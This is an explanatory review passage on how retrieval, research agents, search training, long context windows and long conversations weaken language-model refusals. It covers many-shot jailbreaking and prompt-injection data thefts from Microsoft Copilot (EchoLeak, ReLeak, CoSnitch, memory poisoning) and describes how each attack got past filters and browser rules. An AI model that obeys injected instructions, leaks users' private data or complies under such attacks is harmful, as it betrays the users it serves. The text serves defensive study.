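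Nawal and colleagues think that a page on a dangerous subject activates related knowledge the model already has, whether the page is for, against or neutral on the subject. Their tests support this. When they masked the subject's key terms but left the warnings in place, the models went back to refusing. When they replaced the pages with ones on unrelated subjects, the mean score fell to 1.72, slightly below the score with no page.

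This creates a dilemma for developers, because returning only irrelevant pages would avoid the effect but make the system useless.

The 25% figure compares averages on a scale that starts at 1, so it does not mean that models complied with 25% more requests. The increase also varied widely between models, with the three smaller Qwen models accounting for over 70% of the total and Gemma-3-12B's score falling slightly. It was statistically reliable in five of the eight models.

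Those differences help reconcile this result with the experiment by Indira Saravanan and Fraser, in which related documents made only Qwen-2.5-7B clearly more harmful. Its score also rose steeply here, from 1.97 to 2.90. Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.1-8B showed no reliable increase in either experiment. Susceptibility to harmless but relevant pages therefore seems to be a stable weakness of particular models, which a developer could find by testing.

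### Research agents that write reports

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Research Agents Bring Deeper Harm*, gave seven models the StrongREJECT requests, first directly and then through WebThinker, an open-source research agent. QwQ-32B refused when asked which symptoms to fake in order to get prescription amphetamines, but the agent built on it produced a detailed report.

The researchers counted successes in two ways. A judge model classified each response as a refusal or not, and a simpler test counted any response without a preset refusal phrase as a success.

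| Model | Judge: alone | Judge: in agent | Phrases: alone | Phrases: in agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebThinker-32B | 1% | 63% | 19% | 52% |
| QwQ-32B | 0% | 42% | 7% | 49% |
| Qwen3-32B | 1% | 20% | 10% | 55% |
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | 1% | 43% | 2% | 73% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 1% | 10% | 16% | 77% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0% | 32% | 7% | 87% |
| DeepResearcher-7B | 1% | 22% | 19% | 89% |

Both measures rose for every model, but by different amounts. Qwen2.5-72B looks like one of the worst models by the phrase test and the safest by the judge. The judge's figures deserve more trust, because a long report on the dangers of a drug may contain no refusal phrase and still give a misuser nothing useful. Chen and colleagues also devised a score for technical depth and usefulness, which rose from about 0 to around 2 in all seven models. This score is hard to interpret because the newer GPT-5.4 scored 1.69 on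 its own, even though the judge counted no successes, and the agent raised that only to 1.99. The judge's rate for GPT-5.4 rose from 0% to 10%, which is still a failure, though a smaller one than in most of the open models.

Web access explains little of the change in refusals. Removing retrieval from WebThinker left QwQ-32B's judged success rate about the same, though the reports became less detailed. In a separate comparison, the model's rate was 16% with a role prompt, 19% after adding web access, 23% after adding long worked examples, and 42% with the full workflow. WebThinker gives the model roles such as planner, web explorer and writing assistant, so it receives a harmful request as a series of professional tasks.

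The researchers trained simple classifiers to detect refusal and harmfulness in the model's internal activity as the agent worked. The harmfulness signal was weak while the agent explored the web and strong once it compiled the material into the report, but the refusal signal stayed low even then. Most of the increase in compliance therefore seems to come from dividing the work into steps, while retrieval improves the quality of the result.

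Anyone can find the separate pages, but a research agent also selects from them and organises the result. This makes the marginal-risk argument weaker than it was for single facts on Wikipedia. Chen and colleagues did not measure how much a research agent helps a misuser compared with ordinary search.

### Training a model to search better

Developers improve search agents by rewarding them for correct answers. When Zhan and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B this way, its accuracy on a set of trivia questions rose from 45.5% to 54.9%, and its rate of harmful answers on StrongREJECT rose from 27.3% to 36.3%. It searched more often, and a larger share of its queries were unsafe. But another training algorithm raised accuracy almost as much, to 54.7%, and lowered the harmful rate to 20.0%, so the model could become more accurate without becoming less safe.

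Yang, Padarha and colleagues (2025) found in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning* that search training had made their models less safe in a way that a normal refusal test would miss. The models refused harmful requests about as often as before and usually turned them into harmless queries. Under a stress test, however, the safety ratings of their queries were up to about 70% lower than before search training. The algorithm that had been safer for Zhan and colleagues did more damage here, so the choice of algorithm alone does not ensure safety.

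### Defences and what they cost

Researchers have tried defences at nearly every stage of the process. Unless otherwise noted in the table, percentages are rates of harmful or successful answers to harmful requests.

| Defence | Tested by | Result | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter pages before the model reads them | Nawal and colleagues | Flagged 39% of pages that directly enabled harm | Also flagged 19% of pages that opposed it |
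| Summarise pages first | Nawal and colleagues | Harm score stayed 0.58 above the no-page level | Not reported |
| Filter the final answer | Nawal and colleagues | Cut successes to 5.1%, against 3.6% with no page | Wrongly flagged 21–25% of harmless answers |
| Block unsafe queries | Zhan and colleagues | 36.3% to 31.1% | Almost no loss of accuracy |
| Remove unsafe documents | Zhan and colleagues | 36.3% to 35.2% | No loss of accuracy |
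| Train for accuracy and safety together | Zhan and colleagues | 36.3% to 0.2% | No loss of accuracy |
| Penalise harmful queries during search training | Yang and colleagues | Restored the earlier safety of queries | 0.3% more computing |
| Monitor internal activity at each stage | Chen and colleagues | 42% to 5% | Not measured; may block harmless requests |

Filtering the sources did little, which makes sense if the harmful content often comes from the model. Nawal and colleagues also gave a filter the request and the page together. It caught 86% of the harmful pairs and wrongly flagged none of 488 harmless ones. When they replaced the harmful request with a neutral request to summarise, it caught only 35%, so the filter was responding mostly to the request.

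Zhan and colleagues got the best result from joint training, which rewarded correct answers to ordinary questions, safe and helpful answers to harmful requests, and safe search queries. Part of the improvement came from searching less. On StrongREJECT, the share of requests that led to a search fell from 68.6% to 4.9%. The method worked less well on a 3-billion-parameter model, whose harmful rate fell from 63.5% to 15.0%. The accuracy tests used ordinary trivia and reasoning questions, so they do not show whether the trained agent would refuse a nurse asking about overdoses or a novelist researching a poisoning.

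### What OpenAI reported about its own agents

Nearly all of these experiments used open models with at most 72 billion parameters, and commercial products have more protections. OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (February 2025) reports results for an agent that used an early version of the o3 model. The agent answered 86% of questions about people correctly, compared with 55% for the earlier o1 model, and its rate of made-up answers was 13%, compared with 20% for o1.

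Its safety results were slightly worse than o1's. It avoided unsafe output on 97% of standard disallowed requests, compared with 99% for o1. On a set of jailbreaks, it gave unsafe answers about 7% of the time, compared with 1% for o1. It was also less likely than o1 to refuse harmless requests. These are different models, so search may not be the cause, but the pattern resembles a partial risk offset, since the product was much more accurate but gave a determined misuser a somewhat better chance of getting unsafe output.

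The card also shows how much specific safety work can achieve. Compiling scattered facts about a private person is an obvious misuse of a research agent. A version without safeguards handled 69% of OpenAI's hand-written privacy tests correctly, and the released version handled 96%. OpenAI also trained the model against indirect prompt injection. The success rate of attacks hidden in text fell from between 1.5% and 4% to at most 0.5%, and in tests with images it fell from between 5% and 19% to at most 2.6%. However, OpenAI expected some real attacks to be more advanced than its tests.

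By July, OpenAI's own results no longer showed the trade-off in refusals. Its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) covers a product that combined deep research with Operator's browser. On difficult conversations modelled on real use, the model did better than o3 in all eleven categories of harmful content. For example, it avoided unsafe output on 93% of requests about violent crime, compared with 84% for o3. Its resistance to jailbreaks was about the same. OpenAI had also blocked some websites and added monitoring. The model was less resistant to hijacking than the version of Operator that ran on o3, withstanding 67% of attacks that tried to make it fetch and leak sensitive data, compared with 75%. That test excluded the product's other defences.

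Neither card compares one model's refusal rates with browsing on and off, which would isolate the effect of search. OpenAI did make this comparison for dangerous abilities. Browsing raised deep research's scores in hacking exercises, but the difference fell within the margin of error once the company removed attempts that had found published hints or solutions. Browsing did help in virology troubleshooting, where the test questions had never been online, because the model found useful information. The safety-trained model still refused the company's detailed questions about creating biological threats. OpenAI nevertheless applied its stricter biological safeguards to ChatGPT agent as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe harm.

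## Longer context windows

A search agent keeps everything it has read in its input, so it needs a model that can take in a lot of text at once. At the start of 2023, a context window held around 4,000 tokens, about the length of a long essay. By April 2024 some models accepted a million tokens or more, which Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024) compares to several long novels. People who once had to pick out extracts could now give a model an entire contract or codebase, with less risk of leaving out something important.

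A larger window also has room for many more worked examples, and this turned out to help attackers as well as ordinary users.

### How models learn from their input

Language models can learn a task from examples in the input, without further training. This is called in-context learning. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (Ackerman and Panickssery, 2025) gives the example of a list of English words paired with their French translations. A model that reads the list will translate the next English word, even without an instruction to do so. In-context learning also helps with summarising, arithmetic and newly invented tasks, and results typically improve with more examples.

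Longer context windows can make ordinary work more dependable by letting users give a model more examples. A firm that sorts its invoices in an unusual way can show the model two hundred correctly sorted invoices instead of five. But a model can also learn harmful patterns from examples, including answering questions it would normally refuse.

### Many-shot jailbreaking

In *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024) filled a model's input with invented exchanges in which an assistant answers harmful questions, then put a real harmful question at the end. They generated the exchanges with a model that could follow instructions but had not been trained to refuse. Earlier versions of the attack used a handful of examples, or "shots", and longer context windows made it possible to use hundreds.

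On Anthropic's Claude 2.0, the attack failed with five examples and worked consistently with 256. The requests concerned violent or hateful content, deception, discrimination and regulated goods such as drugs. The longest attacks ran to about 70,000 tokens, and the rate of harmful replies had not levelled off even at that length. At the same average length per example, a 4,000-token window would hold only about 15 examples, so the old limit had accidentally protected models.

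Other companies' models were vulnerable too. On yes-or-no questions that test for traits such as psychopathy, about 128 examples were enough to make Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B give the harmful answers.

Someone who can supply 256 harmful answers may still need the model, because the examples can work even when they come from different subjects than the final question. When Anil and colleagues asked for help with deception, examples from every harmful category except deception worked about as well as examples of deception. Examples about discrimination alone did not work. A misuser could therefore fill the input with a wide range of harmful material that is easy to find or generate, and then ask for something they do not have.

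The basic attack required access to an API, the interface through which programmers send text to a model, because ChatGPT and Claude.ai did not let users insert invented replies into the conversation history. This requirement kept out some casual misusers. A filter that looked for the usual dialogue format would not have stopped the rest, because translating the examples or relabelling the speakers did not slow the model's learning. These changes seemed to make the attack slightly stronger. The researchers suggest that the altered formats were less like the conversations used in safety training, which would make this a case of mismatched generalization.

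### The power law

When an attack almost always fails, counting successes reveals very little about whether it is getting stronger. Anil and colleagues therefore also measured the probability that a model assigned to particular harmful replies. They took the negative logarithm of each probability, which is 0 for a certain reply and larger for less likely ones, and averaged it over many requests. Anil and colleagues found that the average followed a power law:

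−E[log P(harmful reply | n examples)] = C·n^(−α) + K.

Here n is the number of examples, C sets the starting height, and the exponent α sets how quickly the model learns from the examples. K is the floor that the value approaches as the attacker adds examples. If K is 0, the law is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales on both axes, where C determines the intercept and α determines the slope.

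Suppose, for illustration, that the law has K = 0, α = 0.5 and C = 8. With 256 examples, the value is 8/√256 = 8/16 = 0.5, which corresponds to a typical probability of e^(−0.5), or about 61%. With five examples, the value is about 3.6 and the probability is only about 3%. A developer who tested the model with five examples could easily conclude that it was safe.

Now suppose that a defence doubles C to 16. With 256 examples, the probability drops from 61% to 37%, which looks like progress. But an attacker who uses 1,024 examples gets 16/√1,024 = 0.5, and the probability is back at 61%. In general, the number of examples needed to reach a value v is

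n = (C/v)^(1/α).

Doubling C multiplies the number of examples by 2^(1/α), which is four in this case. Halving α instead would raise the number from 256 to 65,536.

Typical probability of the harmful reply in the invented case:

| Examples | No defence (C = 8, α = 0.5) | C doubled | α halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03% | under 0.001% | 0.03% |
| 16 | 14% | 2% | 2% |
| 64 | 37% | 14% | 6% |
| 256 | 61% | 37% | 14% |
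| 1,024 | 78% | 61% | 24% |

Probabilities this high are realistic only for very short replies, such as "yes". Any exact wording of a long reply is improbable, so some of the measured values were in the hundreds. The probability of one particular reply also differs from the attack success rate, which counts every harmful reply the model might give.

Within the Claude 2.0 family, larger models had larger exponents, so they needed fewer examples. In the invented case, raising α from 0.5 to 0.6 would cut the number needed from 256 to about 102. A plausible reason for the size effect is that larger models tend to be better at in-context learning. But evidence from other jailbreaks is mixed on whether larger models are more vulnerable, and this comparison covers only one company's models.

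The model's learning of harmless tasks, such as trivia and common-sense questions, also followed power laws. If the attack relies on the same mechanism as useful learning, developers may struggle to disable the attack without damaging that learning.

The law also doesn't guarantee that a longer attack will do better. In *PANDAS*, Ma, Pan and Farahmand (2025) found that the plain attack on Llama-3.1-8B succeeded slightly less often with 128 examples than with 64.

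### Why training delayed the attack

Anil and colleagues measured how the power law changed during ordinary safety training. Training models to imitate good replies and training them by reward both raised the intercept, making a harmful reply less likely when the prompt contained no examples. Neither method reduced the exponent, so each added example still made a harmful reply more likely, at much the same rate as before.

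They then trained models on the attack itself, using prompts with up to ten harmful examples. In one version the model learned from harmless replies to these prompts, and in another it was penalized for harmful replies. The intercept rose again and the exponent stayed about the same. The models had learned to resist short attacks but could still pick up the harmful pattern from longer ones.

Delaying the attack can be enough if the context window is too small to hold the examples it needs. At the original example length, 1,024 examples would take up about 280,000 tokens, far more than any model of early 2023 could accept but well within a million-token window. A developer who relies on a higher intercept therefore has to check whether it is still high enough whenever the window grows. Attackers can also lower the intercept again by combining methods. Adding a competing-objectives jailbreak,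 of the kind Wei and colleagues described, made harmful replies more likely at every length tested.

Anil and colleagues concluded that an effective solution would have to lower the exponent or raise the floor K. None of their training methods did either by much.

### Changing the prompt instead

Anthropic acknowledged that a shorter context window would prevent the attack entirely, but users would lose the benefits of long inputs. The company had more success with methods that classify or alter a prompt before the model receives it.

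Anil and colleagues tested two such methods against prompts containing 205 examples of deception. Putting examples of refusals at the beginning lowered the attack success rate only from 61% to 54%. Placing written warnings about jailbreaks before and after the prompt lowered it from 61% to 2%. They did not measure whether the warnings made the model less useful for ordinary requests, which matters because the warnings would accompany harmless prompts too.

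Two later studies improved on these defences. Ackerman and Panickssery combined training with input sanitization, which removes the special markers that separate a user's turns from the assistant's, so that an attacker has to imitate them with ordinary text. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on about 4,000 conversations, including attacks that ended in a proper refusal or a polite reply.

Contrary to the earlier finding, training flattened the slope. Adding examples no longer made a harmful reply more likely on three of the four test sets, and on the fourth it increased the likelihood more slowly than before. The trained model also refused fewer harmless requests than it had before training, and it could still learn from harmless examples.

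The difference may come from the lengths used in training. Anil and colleagues trained on attacks with at most ten examples and tested with up to 30, so they were testing whether resistance to short attacks carried over to longer ones. Ackerman and Panickssery trained on attacks with up to 65 examples and tested with up to 48. Their result shows that a model can learn to resist attacks of the lengths it has seen, but not whether it would resist much longer ones. On the fourth test set, they estimated that the attack would start working again at around 256 examples, or 32,000 tokens. They considered this safely beyond the model's context window, which they gave as 8,192 tokens, but Ma and colleagues gave the same model's window as 128,000 tokens.

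*Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents SafeEnd, a defence that requires no training. It adds one example of a refused request after the user's question. On Llama-3.1-8B, SafeEnd cut the success rate of many-shot attacks from 63.5% to 4.2%, and the rate stayed at or below that level with up to 256 harmful examples. It barely changed how often the model refused harmless requests.

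The refusal's position made most of the difference. Placing the same refusal at the start of the input or in the middle reduced the success rate only to 58.0% and 42.5%, respectively. This probably helps to explain why Anil and colleagues found that refusals at the beginning helped so little, while warnings at both the beginning and the end helped so much.

Chen et al. also examined the model's internal activity as it read the same harmful question after 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 harmful examples. With each increase, the activity moved further from the pattern typical of harmful requests and closer to that of harmless ones. They think the examples act like a brief round of harmful training, which the final refusal counteracts. Their mathematical argument for this relies on an approximation that holds only when the examples have a small effect, so it is better evidence for the direction of the change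 than for its size.

SafeEnd's results also indicate that the original attack had weakened against commercial models, succeeding about 10% of the time on GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro with no added defence. Attacks that built up over several turns succeeded much more often, reaching 89% on GPT-4o in one test, but SafeEnd reduced their success rate to zero. A result this clean needs repeating, ideally against attackers who know about the added refusal and try to work around it.

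### Long inputs without an attacker

Longer contexts can affect refusals even when the added text contains no harmful examples. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) gave four models tasks from AgentHarm, a benchmark in which an agent uses simulated tools to carry out harmful requests such as spreading disinformation. They padded the tasks with up to 200,000 tokens. In the main comparison, the padding was random tokens placed after the task.

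Longer contexts affected the models' refusal rates differently. Grok 4 Fast's rate fell from about 80% to about 10%, according to the study's summary, although a sentence in its results describes the rate as only halving. GPT-4.1-nano's rate rose from about 5% to about 40%. GPT-5 refused very often at every length.

Grok's result is less alarming because its score on harmless tasks had fallen to zero by the same point. A model that neither refuses nor completes anything is of little use to someone trying to misuse it. GPT-4.1-nano's higher refusal rate is not clearly an improvement, because its score on harmless tasks fell from 80% to 40%, and Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training caused some of the refusals. The same thing happened in the retrieval experiment with random documents.

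DeepSeek-V3.1 is more concerning, though the effect was small. With up to 50,000 tokens of padding, it refused slightly less often and scored higher on the harmful tasks. Its performance on harmless tasks held up much better than Grok's, so it could still complete harmful tasks that it no longer refused.

Grok accepts inputs of up to two million tokens, but it deteriorated sharply between 50,000 and 100,000. Developers therefore cannot assume that a model stays useful or safe across its whole advertised window. The researchers used the easiest AgentHarm tasks and reached some models through services that may have applied their own filters. The study's figures give developers a reason to test each model at several input lengths, but they are less useful as estimates for other products.

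### Harmful aims spread across the input

A model that reads long documents better can connect facts that appear many pages apart. Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026), in *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, tested whether models would still refuse a harmful request when they had to make such connections to recognise it. They divided each of 100 harmful requests into pieces, none of which contained the whole aim. They scattered the pieces through text from old books and ended with a neutral question. In a comparison condition, the complete request appeared in one place.

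An automated judge scored the replies from 1 to 5, and the researchers counted every reply below 5 as safe. This standard is generous because a partly harmful reply still passes. The table gives the share of safe replies for seven of the fifteen models, averaged over three ways of dividing the requests.

| Model | Whole request, 64,000 tokens | Divided, no added text | Divided, 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
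| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 85% | 78% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 75% | 71% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 100% | 44% | 60% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 81% | 52% |
| GPT-oss-120b | 98% | 91% | 40% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 96% | 35% | 15% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 55% | 27% | 6% |
| Average of all 15 | 95% | 55% | 42% |

Most of the average drop in safe replies came from dividing the request. Without any added text, the average share of safe replies fell from 100% for whole requests to 55% for divided ones. Adding 64,000 tokens of text lowered it by another 13 percentage points. For some models, though, length caused most of the drop. GPT-oss-120b gave safe replies to 91% of divided requests in short inputs but only 40% in long ones. Qwen3-Next, by contrast, became safer in long inputs.

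To check whether confusion explained the models' unsafe replies, Fu and colleagues divided harmless requests in the same way. The smaller GPT-oss-20b worked out what the pieces added up to in 95% to 100% of cases. With harmful requests at the longest length, it gave safe replies only 40% to 53% of the time. It could evidently put the pieces together, but often failed to refuse when the result was harmful.

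At 64,000 tokens, more reasoning raised GPT-oss-120b's share of safe replies from 12% at the lowest reasoning setting to 40% at the middle one and 63% at the highest. GPT-oss-20b's reasoning showed that most of its failures at the low setting came from not recognising the completed aim as harmful, and these became much rarer as the model reasoned for longer. The extra reasoning takes computing time, and more than a third of the larger model's replies were still unsafe at the highest setting.

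One method of extra safety training raised a small reasoning model's share of safe responses to divided requests from 34% to 82%, but it also raised the model's refusal rate on harmless prompts from 1.6% to 41%. None of the fifteen models in the main test is among the leading systems of late 2026, and their results vary so widely that newer models need their own tests.

### When conversations go on for a long time

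A long conversation can also fill a context window. In August 2025, OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges, and that parts of the model's safety training could degrade as a conversation grew. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentioned suicidal intent, but many messages later give an answer that violated its safeguards. The person in OpenAI's example is in distress and is not trying to get around the safeguards.

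Salmani and Lewis (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, measured the effect in GPT-OSS-20B, Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-4-26B using two harmful requests, one for specialised medical advice and one about building weapons. A second copy of the same model played a user who kept pursuing the original aim. They ran 2,500 long conversations for each model and request, and a safety classifier rated every reply.

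The first reply was safe in 85% to 100% of cases, depending on the model and request. This fell to 38% to 61% by the sixth reply and 15% to 44% by the 51st. A test that stopped after one reply would have missed this decline. But the conversations continued after the first unsafe reply, so the later figures partly reflect models continuing with something they had already agreed to do.

The simulated user's messages generally became safer over time while the model's replies became less safe. Salmani and Lewis suggest that earlier requests and concessions stay in the input and make further compliance more likely. If so, a long conversation can build up a real record of requests and concessions, much like the one a many-shot attacker invents. But a message that looks harmless on its own may still refer back to the harmful aim, and the classifier could have missed that. Because the study used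 only two requests and one classifier, its evidence that these models' replies became less safe is stronger than its evidence for why.

Another possible cause is that the model drifts away from its usual role. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) tracked how closely the internal activity of three open models matched their default assistant character. All three moved away from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical conversations about AI. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites earlier evidence that Llama 2 drifted significantly within eight rounds of talking to itself. This drift does not necessarily produce harmful answers, but it could weaken refusals that depend on the model behaving as an assistant.

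OpenAI has since reported improvements. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, October 2025) estimated that the company's latest models stayed over 95% reliable in long conversations chosen because they were likely to cause failures. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, May 2026) reported that further training had improved safe responses in long conversations by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. Without the starting rates, readers can't tell from these percentages how many failures remained. OpenAI still described the problem as a difficult, long-term challenge.

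Better use of a long input may itself be part of the remedy. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes models that became worse at remembering their instructions during long runs. When OpenAI trained one of these models to remember better, the model kept to its intended behaviour for longer.

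## Assistants connected to email, files and memory

A context window big enough for several novels can also hold someone's recent emails, calendar and project files. Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into Microsoft's office software, searches the emails and files that an employee can open and answers from what it finds. This access lets it answer questions that even the best model couldn't answer otherwise, such as what a supplier agreed to by email last week. Some assistants also have a memory, a store of notes about the user that the system adds to later conversations. Someone who has mentioned a nut allergy once should then get suitable recipes without mentioning it again.

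Most of the misusers so far have been users who wanted harmful help. Once an assistant can reach private data, the user is more often the victim. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes an attacker who can email a company's employee but has no direct access to the company's assistant.

### Data and instructions in one stream

Most software keeps commands apart from data. Attackers can sometimes mix the two, as in SQL injection, where they type a database command into a web form, but programmers can prevent this by restricting what each field may contain. Reddy and Gujral point out that this remedy doesn't work for language models, because ordinary language has no fixed format to enforce.

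A model receives the developer's instruction, the documents and the user's question as one sequence of tokens. Developers can put labels around the documents and train the model to ignore commands between those labels. But the labels are also text, and the model follows them only as consistently as it was trained to.

Emails make the distinction especially hard because they are full of legitimate requests, and an attacker's request can look much the same. If a manager asks for the budget by Friday, a good assistant should mention the deadline in its summary and perhaps offer to find the file.

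Rescorla (2026) concludes in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* that an AI system's behaviour becomes untrustworthy as soon as it takes in anything from a third party. That standard is demanding for an email assistant, which would be nearly useless if it never read third parties' messages. Nobody yet knows how to completely secure a system that takes in third-party content, so the best current practice is to assume that the model will misbehave and to limit the damage it can do.

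Developers have mostly added filters that look for suspicious instructions. Ars Technica's *Grok exfiltrates user data when malicious instructions are encrypted* (2026) compares this to putting a guardrail on a dangerous bend instead of banking the road. The article reports that researchers got Grok, xAI's assistant, to leak users' chats and personal information by encrypting the malicious instructions. The attack still worked on 20 August, although the researchers had told xAI about it in June. The method resembles the Base64 attack on GPT-4.

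### What a data theft needs

An injected instruction can steal private data only if the assistant has access to that data, reads text where an attacker could have planted the instruction, and has a way to send data out. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI security, calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". If a hijacked assistant can't send data out, it can only show the secrets to a user who already has access to them.

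An email assistant meets two of the conditions by design, because an inbox is private but anyone who knows its address can write to it. Preventing theft therefore depends heavily on controlling the routes by which data can leave, which are easy to overlook. Even an assistant that can't send email can leak stolen text if it can put the text into a web address and some program then requests that address, because the text will appear in the site operator's records.

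The attacker also doesn't have to break into any files, because the assistant opens them with the employee's permissions. Strict permissions limit how much an attack can reach, but they don't prevent the assistant from passing on what the employee is allowed to read.

### EchoLeak

The best-documented case is EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that the security group Aim Labs found in January 2025. Aim Labs' own account, *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025), calls the technique an "LLM Scope Violation", meaning that text from outside the company gets the model to use data that the sender has no right to see. A single email could expose anything Copilot could access for the employee, including internal files and messages, without the employee clicking anything.

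The email did nothing until the employee asked Copilot a question and the search component fetched the email along with internal documents. This put the attacker's text and the company's confidential material in the same input. The email contained hidden instructions for Copilot to pick out the most sensitive details and include them in a web address in its answer.

Microsoft had three defences against this, and Reddy and Gujral explain how the attack got past each of them:

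| Defence | Why it failed |
|---|---|
| A classifier that looked for injected instructions | The email read like an ordinary request to its human recipient |
| A filter that removed outside links from answers | It recognised one way of writing a link and missed another |
| A browser rule that blocked images from unapproved sites | It allowed a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch outside addresses on request |

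Because the address belonged to an image, the employee's software requested it automatically when it displayed the answer. The email also instructed Copilot not to cite it, so the employee would have seen at most a broken image. The last failure resembles the loss of the Mars Polar Lander, in that two reasonable design choices caused a failure when combined. The browser rule trusted a Microsoft service, and the Teams service fetched outside pages for previews, which together allowed the data to be sent out.

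Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, before Aim Labs published its findings on 11 June, and customers didn't have to install anything. Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* (2025) found no sign of malicious use, and Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users* reports Microsoft's statement that attackers had not accessed sensitive user data.

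Reddy and Gujral describe EchoLeak as the first known case of prompt injection being turned into actual data theft from a product in use, but similar attacks came earlier. Willison had seen related ones in about a dozen products. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a similar flaw in the same assistant, which a researcher found in February 2024 and Microsoft fixed that July. A phishing email got Copilot to search the user's inbox and hide the results in a link, but the user then had to click on it. EchoLeak's important change was to remove the need for that click.

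Some of the remedies make the assistant less useful. Microsoft reportedly added options to stop Copilot from using outside emails in certain contexts. Reddy and Gujral go further and propose that answers draw only on internal sources unless the user asks for outside ones. An employee who asked about a project might then miss the customer's latest objection. Reddy and Gujral's case study relied on public information and did not test any of the proposed defences, so it does not show how much safer this restriction would make the assistant.

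### Three more leaks in the same assistant

A year and a half after the fix, an attacker could still hijack Microsoft 365 Copilot with an unread email. *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026), published on 3 December by the security company Cato Networks, presents three new ways to steal data from Copilot without the user clicking anything. All three began like EchoLeak, with Copilot retrieving an attacker's message while answering an ordinary question and following the instructions in it (Tamilselvan, 2026, *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaws Allow Zero-Click Data Theft*).

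The attacks differed in how the data got out. In one, the browser correctly restricted the sources of images, but its rule did not cover an outside request made by a trusted Microsoft service that helped display the answer. In another, Copilot created a document and saved it to the company's online storage. Between one and eight minutes after the conversation ended, something requested the address hidden in the document, even though nobody had opened it. The researchers got the same result with Word, Excel, PowerPoint and PDF files. The timing suggested an automated link check. If so, a safety feature sent out the stolen data. The remaining attack went through Copilot's code sandbox.

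Microsoft patched the flaws, and Cato knew of no customers affected. Faisal (2026), in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*, quotes the researchers' conclusion that "too little progress has been made." Cato sells AI security products, so it has an interest in a negative conclusion, but the findings support it in one respect. Microsoft had closed the route EchoLeak used to send data out, but hostile emails could still get past its classifier.

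### The Copilot password case

In August 2026, the security company Varonis described how a single click could expose a password in someone's inbox. Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) is about Copilot Personal, Microsoft's consumer assistant, although Ars Technica named the business version in its report.

The victim clicked a link to the real Copilot website. The link contained a request, and an undocumented setting made Copilot act on it immediately, as though the victim had typed it. Copilot could then search the victim's connected Gmail account, and in one test it found an email containing a password in plain text. To send such data out, the attack had Copilot fetch and summarise a web page whose address contained the stolen text. This fetch looked like any other that Copilot might make.

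The hostile request reached Copilot through the channel meant for the user, so the theft did not rely on Copilot mistaking an email for an instruction. Even a model that could separate data from instructions perfectly might have obeyed the request. Copilot's access to the inbox made an otherwise ordinary website flaw much more serious.

Copilot helped the researchers find the flaw. They asked it why a link couldn't run a request automatically, and kept asking follow-up questions about its explanations. While explaining why the attack would fail, Copilot revealed the undocumented setting. Clear explanations of a product's limits are also useful to ordinary users, so a developer can't simply train an assistant not to give them.

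Varonis reported the problem in December 2025, and Microsoft released the patches on 18 August 2026. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* gives its severity as 8.8 out of 10. Varonis saw no evidence that criminals had used it. Earlier in the year, Varonis had found SearchLeak, a similar one-click attack on the business version of Copilot that could take emails and security codes. Microsoft rated SearchLeak critical, according to the Cloud Security Alliance.

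The demonstrated thefts from Microsoft's assistants differ mainly in what the victim had to do and how the data left:

| Case | Victim's part | How the data left | Patched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 email flaw | Clicked a link in the answer | In the link's address | July 2024 |
| EchoLeak | Asked an ordinary question | Image request through Teams | May 2025 |
| CoSnitch | Clicked an attacker's link | Copilot's page fetching | August 2026 |
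| ReLeak, display | Asked an ordinary question | Request by a Microsoft service | November 2026 |
| ReLeak, documents | Asked an ordinary question | Background processing of a saved file | November 2026 |

### Hostile entries in an assistant's memory

An attacker who can write to an assistant's memory can influence conversations long after the attack. In a separate part of the CoSnitch research, Varonis researchers published a web page containing hidden text and asked Copilot to summarise it. Copilot produced a normal-looking summary but also saved the hidden instructions to the user's memory, where they applied to every later conversation.

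Changing the password, signing out or re-registering the device didn't remove the entries. Companies would normally take these steps after a break-in. Varonis calls the entries permanent, but a user could delete them in the memory settings. Few people would think to look there, though, and the attack left nothing in the records that security software usually checks.

In one example, the researchers planted a claim in Copilot's memory that a known software vulnerability posed no risk. Someone who relied on Copilot's advice might then leave the vulnerability unpatched. This can cause harm without any data leaving the system, so the lethal trifecta describes data theft better than prompt injection as a whole. Blocking every way for data to leave would not have protected the memory, but requiring the user's approval before Copilot saved anything from a web page probably would have, if the user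 read the entry first.

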